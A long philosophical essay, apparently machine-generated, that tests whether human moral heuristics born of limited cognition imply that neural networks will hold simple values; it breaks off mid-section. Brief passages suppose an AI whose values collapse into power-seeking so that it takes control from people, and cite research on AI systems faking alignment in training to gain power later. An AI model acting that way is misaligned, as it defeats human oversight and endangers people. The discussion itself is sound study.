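# Human moral heuristics and AI value simplicity: where the comparison between limited minds and limited networks fails

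## The argument from human moral rules to simple AI values

A moral heuristic is a short rule or cue that gives a moral verdict without weighing everything relevant. Examples include "first come, first served" and "keep your promises". A common explanation for such rules is bounded cognition, meaning thinking under limits of time, attention, memory and information. People cannot work out the best act every time, so they use these rules instead. Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) extend this explanation to neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. According to these arguments, networks also have limited capacity, so they will come to hold simple values. The strength of that inference depends on how similar the two kinds of limit are.

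In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues told volunteers about an urgent care doctor who treats ten waiting patients in order of arrival. The volunteers saw each patient's symptoms, how severe they were and how long the patient had waited. The person at the head of the line was never the sickest. To follow the queue, the doctor only needs to know who came first, but doing the most good requires comparing all ten patients on how ill they are and how long each would take to treat.

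The rule is probably short in part because the doctor's mind is limited. Ten patients with three facts apiece make thirty facts, which is a lot for working memory, the small amount of information a mind can hold and use at one moment. But the volunteers could set the rule aside. When the complaints ranged from mild to moderate, they rated treating the first in line at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale of acceptability. When the complaints ranged from moderate to severe, the average fell to 4.0, and more people chose a sicker patient. So they could compare the patients, though doing so may have taken effort. They seem to have made that effort when the stakes were higher, as resource rationality predicts (the view that minds choose the method with the best balance of result against mental effort).

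The queue also has advantages that would remain if the doctor could think without limit. In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) argue that waiting has no moral weight in itself, and that queues are justified for other reasons. A clinic with a queue can start treating people as soon as one patient arrives, whereas picking the neediest patient or drawing lots requires somebody to identify all the candidates first. Intensive care doctors usually do not know who will need the next bed, or when. People can also form a queue without a manager, as strangers do at a buffet. If the candidates have roughly equal claims and nobody can predict the order of arrival, a queue is nearly as fair as a lottery. And once a reasonably just queue exists, a person who cuts in takes advantage of everyone who waited their turn.

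The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, separates bounds in the mind, such as limited memory, from bounds in the world, such as noisy and unreliable samples of information. Much of what keeps the queue rule short is in the world, since a doctor with a faster brain still would not know who will arrive in the next hour. Hospitals also seldom rely on the queue alone. John and Millum point out that where staff can easily learn of relevant differences between patients, such as in triage or organ allocation, they consider patients' prospects of benefit as well as waiting time.

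### The inference in four steps

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through long chains of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers start with random parameters and adjust them by gradient descent. They run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, calculate which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, change them all slightly, and repeat this a very large number of times. The final parameters determine whatever rules or values the network has. Parameter capacity is the amount of information the parameters can store, measured in bits.

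The argument then goes as follows.

1. Human moral rules are simple.
2. They are simple because human cognition is limited.
3. Neural networks are limited too.
4. So networks will hold simple values.

The opening premise is useful only if human morality is simple in the same respect as the values in the conclusion. The rule "first come, first served" is short, but the doctor's values may not be.

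The second step is a causal claim that can be tested. If it is correct, easing the limit should make the rules longer or lead people to drop them. If the clinic would keep its queue even after every doctor's memory had doubled, limited memory does not explain the queue.

The third step is true of every physical system, so it establishes very little until somebody names the limited resource and shows that it runs short. Wu and colleagues assume that AI systems do not face the computational constraints of human minds, and they mention the option of having such systems always use the most precise and effortful method of moral judgment. Their assumption goes too far if it means that networks have no limits at all, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks networks run into limits in the same place as human minds.

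Even a network with limited capacity might not simplify its values. It could instead store fewer facts about geography, or a cruder grammar of Finnish. The conclusion that its values will be simple therefore requires a reason to think that limited capacity would simplify the network's ultimate aims, which may be a tiny part of everything it stores.

People and networks differ in which resource is scarce, where their rules came from, who enforces those rules, and how they learn them. These differences could undermine the inference from human moral rules to simple AI values.

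The most serious problem with the comparison may be that human minds and neural networks are short of different resources. A doctor in a busy clinic is short of time and attention when choosing, while a network with limited parameters is short of storage. The rule "Treat whoever will benefit most" is five words long, but applying it takes a great deal of work. A wall chart that ranks four hundred complaints by urgency takes up much more room, but a nurse can consult it in seconds. Two limited agents can therefore have opposite needs, since one short of time should want the chart and one short of storage should want the five-word rule.

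People inherited their moral rules from natural selection and a long history of living together. A language model gets its rules from text that people wrote and from the outputs its developers chose to reward. It could learn "first come, first served" by imitation, even if its own limits didn't require such a short rule. A short rule in a network's behavior is therefore weak evidence about the network's capacity.

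Enforcement varies even among people. John and Millum observe that in most of the United Kingdom, whoever reaches the bus stop first boards first, and others resent a passenger who gets on out of turn. In many parts of the United States, people would be baffled by someone who tried to insist on that order. British and American commuters have the same working memory, but their neighbors expect them to follow different rules and will scold them for breaking those rules. A network in training has only a score that developers designed, with no neighbors to enforce a rule.

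Finally, people learn moral rules from a modest number of incidents, with correction and explanation, while gradient descent trains a network on an enormous number of examples. A learner with few examples has good reason to prefer a short rule, since a long one would mostly be guesswork. Only experiments can settle how far that reason still applies when examples are plentiful.

### Three things that can be simple

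Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "simple", which can describe a decision procedure, a single rule in a large set, or an agent's ultimate values.

A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose an act. "Take the next person in line" is a simple one. It leaves open what the doctor cares about, which might include the patients' health, fair treatment, the clinic's reputation and getting home on time. Moral philosophers have long distinguished decision procedures from the standard that makes an act right. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, holds that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. Act-consequentialists still deny that rules play any part in what makes an act right. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest and most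 obvious version of act-consequentialism as using calculation both to choose acts and to determine which are right. An agent can separate the two, since a doctor could value only total welfare and still always follow the queue.

A set of rules can be long even if each rule in it is short. A clinic may see patients with chest pain first, see infants early, keep records private and honor promised appointments. Each of these rules is short, but the full set, with its exceptions and some way of settling conflicts between rules, may be very long. People's use of short rules therefore doesn't show that the whole set they rely on is short.

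Value simplicity is how briefly an agent's ultimate values can be described, given the concepts the agent already has. The conclusion about AI requires simplicity in this sense, and the evidence that human values have it is poor. *Complexity of value*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argues the opposite, that a few simple rules can't sum up what people care about. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, power, adventure and peace. The length of the list doesn't prove that human values are complex, because the items could still have a simple common source. The page also allows that the morally relevant values might form a smaller, tractable group. But anyone who starts from the premise that human values are simple has to reconcile it with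 the list, and the shortness of queue rules doesn't help them do so.

Limits can even increase the number of values a mind has. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks why people do not simply want to spread their genes, given that natural selection favors nothing else. He answers that selection cannot redesign a brain from scratch, and that early brains could not foresee that a child who ate fatty food now would live through the winter. So animals evolved an immediate reward for eating fat, and further rewards for nest-building, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex. When brains later became able to plan, they planned how to get these things. Selection for reproduction alone had produced many separate desires, which people now pursue whether or not doing so helps them reproduce, for example by eating chocolate or using birth control. The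 essay offers evolutionary reasoning and no data of its own, but it describes a plausible way for limited minds to acquire complicated values, which the four-step argument does not account for.

### Value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an early statement of the claim about AI in *Value systematization* (2023). He uses the term for a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values, meaning concepts it finds desirable for their own sake, as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The process trades off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, the preservation of the agent's existing values and goals. How simple a value is depends on the agent's picture of the world. For example, "doing what God wants" is an odd thing to value for someone who doesn't believe in any gods.

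Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. A person starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about welfare, treating the other intuitions as consequences of that concern. Ngo compares this to relativity, since both theories give clear answers where their predecessors gave none. But the change can require giving up a lot of what the person used to value. Someone who once valued honesty for itself may decide that it matters only as a means, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. For this reason, he thinks, utilitarianism attracts mostly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In other examples, people give up less. Concern for oneself and the people nearby widens to a much larger moral circle, many separate worries about harm to nature become an environmentalist's identity, and a child's wish to win games grows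 into a wish for large achievements.

None of the people in Ngo's examples is short of working memory. An overworked doctor falls back on seeing patients in order of arrival, not on utilitarianism. Systematizing values usually takes leisure and reflection, and the result can be harder to apply than what it replaced, because a utilitarian who calculates from first principles has more to compute than someone who keeps promises. Ngo answers that an agent can work out useful subgoals once and then rely on them, which spreads the extra computation over many acts. Either way, his examples concern ultimate values, while the doctor's queue is a procedure. His case for AI rests mainly on the tendency of training to favor simple solutions and on the trouble that ill-defined values cause when they clash, not on the second step of the inference. He even remarks that brains are under tighter limits of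 size and data than networks are.

If he is right about AI, a system could become dangerous as its values become simpler. It might begin with a mixed set of values, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and a liking for more tools, and behave acceptably because each value limits the others. If some of them then merged into "gaining power over the world", the new value would apply everywhere and could give the system a reason to take control from people.

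Ngo calls the idea speculative and warns against relying too heavily on human morality as evidence for it. He suspects that people feel a stronger urge to systematize their moral views than anything else; hardly anyone tries to derive their tastes in food from one principle. Examples from ethics may therefore exaggerate how much minds in general systematize, and he expects that AIs may do it much less than people do. One commenter on the post added that the examples reflect modern, educated Westerners, who may have carried the habit over from science.

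Another reader objected to the parallel itself, arguing that people systematize their values when they do moral philosophy, which has little to do with gradient descent or evolution. The reader also questioned why an agent that values three things for their own sake would replace them with a fourth that summarizes them, when it could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals often give no definite answer when they conflict, and that a capable mind will notice and repair such gaps. That seems right, but the repair need not be a simpler value. A third commenter pointed out that a person can settle a conflict by adding a special case, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", and compared this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve.

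## Theories of why limited minds use moral rules

The idea that people use simple rules because their thinking is limited goes back to Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science. In the 1950s Simon argued that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both a person's surroundings and the limits of their mind. He suggested that people should often take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, and he called this satisficing. Suppose somebody wants to win at least $5 and can pick one of seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the other five.

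Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that psychologists since Simon have often invoked bounded rationality loosely, without stating which limit is at work or how it restricts thinking, so that countless ways of deciding fit the claim. To make it precise, they borrow from AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s, who asked what program would perform best on a given machine that has to respond in real time. Lieder and Griffiths put the human brain in the machine's place. Their theory of human shortcuts therefore comes partly from a theory about machines, which were assumed from the start to have limits too.

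### The price of thinking

For a single decision, the resource-rational method is the one that maximizes this quantity:

*expected value of the result − expected cost of thinking*

While a person deliberates about one decision, they can't give the same attention to another, and the world keeps changing. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already solved the problem of deciding under these limits for most decisions, so a person can usually rely on a ready-made rule. The rule has to be fairly general. Having a separate rule for every situation would take far too much time and effort, partly because the person would have to find the right one each time.

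The value in the formula is an input. A researcher first states what the person is trying to achieve, then lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each one takes, and then works out which method does best. The method can be very crude, but the goal does not change.

Suppose a doctor can either follow the queue or compare all the patients, and the total achievable value is *S*. Following the queue requires no thought and secures 90% of *S*. Comparing secures 99%, but the thinking uses up 5 units of value, so it yields 0.99*S* − 5. Comparing is better when 0.09*S* exceeds 5, which means *S* is above about 56. If thinking used up 100 times less value, the threshold would fall to about 0.56.

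| Value at stake | Follow the queue | Compare, thinking cost 5 | Compare, thinking cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −4.90 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 18 | 14.8 | 19.75 |
| 100 | 90 | 94 | 98.95 |

Suppose two doctors want the same thing for their patients, but thinking takes one of them much more effort. When 20 units are at stake, that doctor should follow the queue, and the other should compare patients.

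The threshold also depends on how much accuracy the extra thought adds. If comparing patients secured only 90.5% of the value, the threshold would be 1,000 with the effort of comparing still set at 5. If the information about patients were so unreliable that comparing did no better than the queue, the queue would be the better rule however little effort thinking took. Gigerenzer's bounds in the world, such as noisy samples, keep a rule in use in this way, so making thinking easier removes only the rules that people follow to save thought.

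A weakness of this style of explanation is that researchers revise the limits they assumed when a model's predictions fail. With enough freedom to choose those limits, they could make almost any moral rule look like a sensible use of limited thought. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a methodological device and think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The explanation is more convincing when an experimenter has directly changed the mental effort a moral judgment takes or the stakes, for example by burdening people's memory or by describing the waiting patients as sicker.

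### Which limits machines share

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A human life lasts less than a million hours, which limits the data a person can learn from. Computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

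Machines largely escape the limits on time and communication. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). A person speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also copy what one system has learned into another. People may keep their moral rules short because children see few examples, or because adults have to pass the rules on in words. Neither reason applies to most machines, although Griffiths notes exceptions, such as software that has to adapt quickly to a new user.

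Machines partly share the human limit on computation. Engineers can buy more, but every use still costs money. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their operators pay for each token of it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running such models, and that higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with the difficulty of the question. The same questions may even require more thinking from both people and models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models' reasoning tokens with people's response times on the same items and, after allowing for item length, found a highly significant correlation for GPT-OSS-120B.

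These results give a machine a reason to use shortcuts when little is at stake, but they concern the computation needed to work out an answer, not the space needed to store a set of values.

Griffiths also gives an example in which people and machines have the same goal but very different methods. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any scrambled position in at most 20 moves, but these shortest solutions have little underlying structure, and Griffiths describes a gigantic lookup table that holds them. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorize between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences, and a short booklet can explain the whole method. The more limited solver has the method that is shorter to describe, but its goal of getting one color on each face is no simpler than the computer's.

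### Rules as approximations of agreement

Applying resource rationality to morality requires saying what moral thinking is for. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that it serves mutual benefit. They draw on contractualism, a family of views in moral philosophy that judge an arrangement by whether the people it affects would agree to it, but their own theory is about psychology. In their account, everyone affected by a decision would ideally negotiate. That is usually impractical, so people use substitutes that take less effort.

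This kind of agreement does not always produce the largest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to accept. The Nash solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, instead maximizes the product of the two gains. Each person gets five tokens, worth $5 and $10, for a product of 50 and a total of only $15.

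People can save effort on negotiation by imagining what the others would accept, or by relying on what they accepted before. They can also cover many cases at once by agreeing on a rule or on how much weight each person's welfare gets. Following a stored rule takes the least effort, because it requires neither an imagined negotiation nor a forecast of the consequences. But the rule can't be too specific or too general. A rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at one particular café on May 7 would hardly ever be useful, even though it would never be wrong. The rule "Don't do anything!" would apply to every situation, usually wrongly.

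The theory predicts that people will think harder when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. In one study that Levine and colleagues describe, participants judged a case in which a person could earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor could not be reached. Their judgments fitted a model in which painting the house is acceptable if the neighbor gets enough of the money that they would have agreed to it, rather than a simple application of the rule against interfering with other people's property.

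Other psychologists have argued that moral rules approximate whatever would produce the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues reply that some rules are better explained as approximating what people would agree to. A promise, for example, binds a person until the other party releases them, even if breaking it would do slightly more good overall. But "don't steal" serves either aim well enough most of the time, so knowing only that a person follows it isn't enough to tell which aim is behind it. This is a serious obstacle to inferring values from rules.

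The theory doesn't cover all of morality. Levine and colleagues exclude the condemnation of some victimless acts, and they think the sense of duty to one's own children probably has a different origin. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they understate the gaps, which include judgments about animals and people not yet born. Levine, Chater and colleagues use the criticisms to revise the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. The original article also describes some advantages of rules that have little to do with saving thought. It is easier to see whether somebody followed a rule than whether they gave everyone's welfare the right weight, so rules help people decide whom to trust.

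Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems. Such systems also lack complete information and face limits of time, energy and money. The system would choose whichever method has the highest expected value of

*product of everyone's gains − cost of the method*

The cost includes computation, the effort of asking people what they want, and the complexity of storing a rule.

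To test the idea, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can contact. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule gave the same answer as simulating a negotiation. In the 120 hard cases, achieving mutual benefit required breaking the rule. Models prompted to follow rules used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both but used the most tokens. A third prompt told models to choose a method according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. These models were highly accurate on the easy cases with fewer tokens, and they negotiated more on the hard ones. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist standard. The experiment therefore shows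 that models can be prompted to use more tokens to agree more closely with that standard, but it does not establish what the models value.

More computation and better information could also make a system's behavior less rule-bound. Levine, Franklin and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Every neighbor has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, but a police officer who doesn't know this will reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could allow an exception. Its behavior would be harder to summarize than the officer's, even though both were protecting the same neighbors.

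### Breadth, depth and moral regret

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) starts from the moral problem and analyses how much work it requires, whereas the theories above start from a mind and explain which method suits it. The paper represents a situation as a network of people or groups, with links between those who affect one another. Breadth is the number of people or groups a reasoner distinguishes, plus the number of links between them. Depth is how many steps into the future the reasoner traces the consequences.

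With a fixed budget for thinking, more of one means less of the other. In their model, a reasoner with breadth *b* and depth *H* pays

*αb + βbHᵖ*

where *α* and *β* are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first part is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of working out what will happen. If the first part is small and *p* is 1, a reasoner who doubles the breadth has to halve the depth. If *p* is 2, the depth falls by about 29%. Kanwal and colleagues chose this formula because it is easy to work with, and they offer no measurements of what moral thinking costs real people.

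They define moral regret as the value that a limited reasoner loses compared with an unlimited one. Their example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions quickly reduce polarization but also cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. The value of each option is negative because polarization and disagreement count as losses in the model.

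A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three users, including the connector, because that option is worth −0.088 and sanctioning only the extremists is worth −0.297. At ten steps, the resentment has had time to spread, and sanctioning only the extremists becomes the better option, at −0.581 against −0.715 for all three. With unlimited foresight the values are −0.634 and −0.955, so the short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists has the same regret however far ahead they look, because they cannot treat the connector differently.

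All these moderators use the same measure of welfare, but someone watching the short-sighted one might conclude that this moderator cared only about quick results, or didn't care about the connector. A limited reasoner can easily look like someone with simpler values, and more resources for reasoning would reveal the difference.

Kanwal and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole ethical theories. An act utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare, uses limited mental effort to consider effects broadly. A contractualist considers a few people in depth, and a virtue ethicist relies on trained dispositions without thinking any steps ahead. Rules save work by ruling out many options before any calculation begins. On this view, people who share values can still disagree because they divide their effort differently.

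Limits on thinking seem to explain some disagreements between moral theories, but not all of them. The utilitarian model adds up everyone's welfare, while the contractualist model counts only the welfare of whoever fares worst. Two agents who differed this way would often choose differently even with unlimited time to think, so they disagree about what is good as well as about how to economize on thinking. Kanwal and colleagues call their descriptions of the theories caricatures and accept that some disagreements concern welfare itself.

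They warn that an AI system that imitates human judgments may also copy human limits. They prefer moral reasoning that expands with a system's capacity. In their model, such growth means more distinctions and longer foresight, while the underlying measure of welfare stays the same.

### The archangel and the prole

A thought experiment by the British philosopher R. M. Hare shows how much procedures and values can differ. *Moral Conflicts* (1978) describes two extreme characters. One, the archangel, has superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, he considers every detail and consequence at once and reaches a judgment he could accept whichever person's place he occupied. Hare argues that this amounts to doing what is best overall for everyone involved.

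The other character is the prole, whom Hare names after the lower class in George Orwell's novel *1984*. The prole can't reason critically about morality even when he has time. He depends on principles he learned from others through education or imitation. Hare thinks that everyone resembles both characters to some degree and should reason like the archangel only when they can trust themselves to do it well.

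Hare argues that principles for ordinary use have to be fairly simple, because people must be able to learn them and because new situations resemble old ones only in their main features. Without such principles, a person would be like a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to keep working out how to use the wheel and brake. Simple principles also protect people from their own bias, since somebody in trouble can easily persuade themselves that a lie will do a lot of good and hardly any harm. This last reason might still apply to someone who thought much faster, because they could also find excuses faster.

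In the clinic, the archangel needs no queue or list of urgent symptoms because he can immediately tell what would be best for everyone. The prole needs the clinic's whole set of short rules, from chest pain to promised appointments. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes. If so, people must either reason critically very often or add many exceptions and priorities to their rules. The archangel's aim can be stated in one short sentence, but the limited mind needs a longer set of rules.

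However, Hare derives the archangel's single criterion from a separate argument about what moral words mean, not from the archangel's intelligence. An archangel who valued knowledge, beauty and friendship for their own sakes wouldn't need rules either, because he could weigh these values against one another in each case. An agent's capacity for thought therefore affects whether it needs rules, but neither limited nor unlimited thought makes its values simple.

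Plentiful computation might give a real machine some of the archangel's powers of thought, but the machine could still lack the patients' medical histories, or its training could have biased its judgment. It might then have good reason to keep some rules that the archangel could discard.

### Rules that people come to value for themselves

A defender of the link between limits and values could reply that people who follow a rule as a procedure for years may come to care about it for its own sake. In that case, a limit on thinking would have changed what they value. Levine and colleagues give this reply some support. They describe rules as a way of giving actions "intrinsic value", so that a person can choose without working out the consequences. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) cites the persistence of such automatic judgments, among other evidence,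 to argue that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

But a stored preference for an action isn't necessarily an ultimate value. Levine and colleagues compare moral rules to the habit of avoiding a stove after being burned by it once. Hardly anyone values distance from stoves for its own sake, and a person who knows the stove is cold will lean on it. One way to test a moral rule is to see whether people still follow it when it no longer serves its purpose. A driver who ignores an "emergency vehicles only" sign once the emergency is over was treating the rule as a tool, while a driver who still feels bound by it may have come to value the rule for its own sake.

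Hare thinks many moral principles become more than "rules of thumb". He objects to that term because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt, while a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise does. He thinks this guilt is useful because it makes self-serving exceptions harder, and that parents deliberately instil it in their children. The need to save thought may explain why moral rules are short, but people care about the rules because of their upbringing, and a machine could need short rules without having had anything like that upbringing.

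Even when rules do become values, they usually make a person's values more complex. A doctor who began by caring only about patients' welfare, and who now also cares about queues, promises and privacy for their own sakes, has four ultimate values instead of one. The doctor's values would become simpler only if a rule replaced the aim it originally served, so that the doctor cared about the order of the queue and no longer about the patients. That can happen, but repeated use of a rule doesn't guarantee it. Hare, for example, imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about what is in the trunk. He would feel guilty about the lie but tell it anyway, because he would still care what happened to her.

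## Theories of why trained networks might hold simple values

People may keep their moral rules short to save thought, but a neural network could end up with simple values because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks in training to settle on simpler mappings from inputs to outputs among those that fit the data. If this bias extends to goals, an AI system could come to hold simple values even with ample capacity for complicated ones. Whether it extends that far depends partly on what "simple" means, and researchers' measures of simplicity don't always agree.

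### Measures of simplicity

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity that writers on AI often treat as one. One is the length of the code a programmer would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen machine. That length depends on the machine or language, and no procedure can compute it in general. Theorists often ignore the choice of language because translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but Carlsmith isn't sure that this number is small enough to ignore when comparing goals.

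The other measure of simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly relies on this one because it doesn't require translating the algorithm into code, and because parameters are a resource that training has to work with. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other tasks, which could improve the network's score.

A rule's simplicity can depend heavily on the measure used. "Treat whoever will benefit most" is only five words in English, but it would be an enormous Python program, because the programmer would have to spell out what counts as a benefit. A network that already has a concept of benefit might need hardly any additional parameters to adopt the rule.

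Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean merely "likely in advance". If each of a thousand townspeople is equally likely to be the murderer, the murderer is more likely to be a man than a man with brown hair and a dog, and someone might call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason alone. But if simple goals are just the likely ones, the claim that training favors simple goals is true by definition and can't help predict which goals a network will learn.

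Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to list the cases it gets wrong, so a long rule can score better than a short one with many exceptions. Measures of this kind apply to almost any problem, but *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that they are hard to calculate for neural networks. Its own measure approximates a network's predictions with polynomials and treats the network as simpler if a low-degree polynomial is enough. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) adapts description length to networks by treating a function as simple if a large share of the possible parameter settings produces it, because then the parameters don't have to be precise. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested a related estimate of complexity on Pythia language models with up to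 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. Both measures describe a network as a whole, not the part of it that might hold a goal.

### The bias toward simple functions

Large networks often have enough parameters to memorize all their training data, yet they usually do well on new data too. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues offered an influential explanation. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), they showed that a network's possible parameter settings are heavily weighted toward functions of low complexity. So a network is likely to learn a simple function that fits the training data, if there is one.

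Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this bias in a small network and then varied it. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, which allows 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express all of them. The researchers set its parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each setting produced. The probability of a function *f* fell exponentially as its complexity *K* rose, and was at most roughly

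*P(f)* ≈ 2⁻ᵃᴷ⁺ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants.

They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. A network with a strong bias did far better if the correct function was simple. Starting from more widely scattered parameters weakened the bias, and the network then made many more mistakes on simple functions. Both versions did badly on very complex functions.

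Limited capacity can't explain this result, because the network could represent every function and still ended up with simple ones. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) adds that larger networks often seem to have more simplicity bias, although they can express more. If a shortage of parameters made networks simple, larger ones should be less simple.

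The bias toward simple functions doesn't guarantee a simple result. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. In the strongly biased network, the bias and the larger number of complex functions roughly canceled, and random settings produced functions of high and low complexity about equally often. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but the network mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them.

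*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that simplicity bias can keep transformers, the network design behind most language models, from learning the right rule. The researchers trained transformers to apply a rule to strings of bits after flipping some of the bits at random, then tested them on clean strings. The transformers learned certain special rules well, such as reporting the majority value among a few chosen bits. On randomly picked rules, they typically came close to the best possible score on noisy strings but failed on clean ones. The noise had made a simpler function about as good a predictor as the true rule, and the transformers learned that function instead. LSTMs, an older design with less of this bias, also failed, for different reasons. If something similar happens with values, a network that learns from garbled accounts of moral cases might acquire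 a cruder standard than the one behind the verdicts.

Engineers have some control over the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks with special components that favor complex functions instead.

Networks can also fail to learn a pattern that a very short program could describe. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted new orbits accurately, which Newton's law of gravity would have let it do compactly. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of data. They concluded that it had learned piecemeal shortcuts.

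*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbors. When Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the training examples, their transformer learned to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newtonian forces. What is simplest for a network therefore depends on how engineers built it, and a goal that is easy to state in English or physics may not be simple for a particular network.

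### How much data a detailed code needs

Description length makes it possible to calculate when a learner should prefer a short moral code to a long one. Suppose Code A is a single principle that takes 100 bits to state and gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases. Code B has fifty rules, takes 2,000 bits to state, and is wrong in 0.5% of cases. If every verdict is either "right" or "wrong", the learner can correct a mistake by recording which case it was. Picking out one case among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so the total for each code is

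*bits to state the code + number of errors × log₂ N*

With 200 cases, each error adds about 7.6 bits. Code A makes ten errors, for a total of about 176 bits, and Code B makes one, for a total of about 2,008. With 10,000 cases, each error adds about 13.3 bits, and Code A makes 500 errors while Code B makes 50.

| Number of cases | Code A (one principle) | Code B (fifty rules) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 176 bits | 2,008 bits |
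| 1,000 | 598 bits | 2,050 bits |
| 10,000 | 6,744 bits | 2,664 bits |

Code B becomes the better choice at about 3,600 cases. The learner states the code once, but the list of errors keeps growing with more cases, so the best code is simple when data is scarce and becomes more detailed as data accumulates.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks follow this logic. In their theory, a learner picks the model *p* with the smallest value of

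*L(p) + N × D(p)*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

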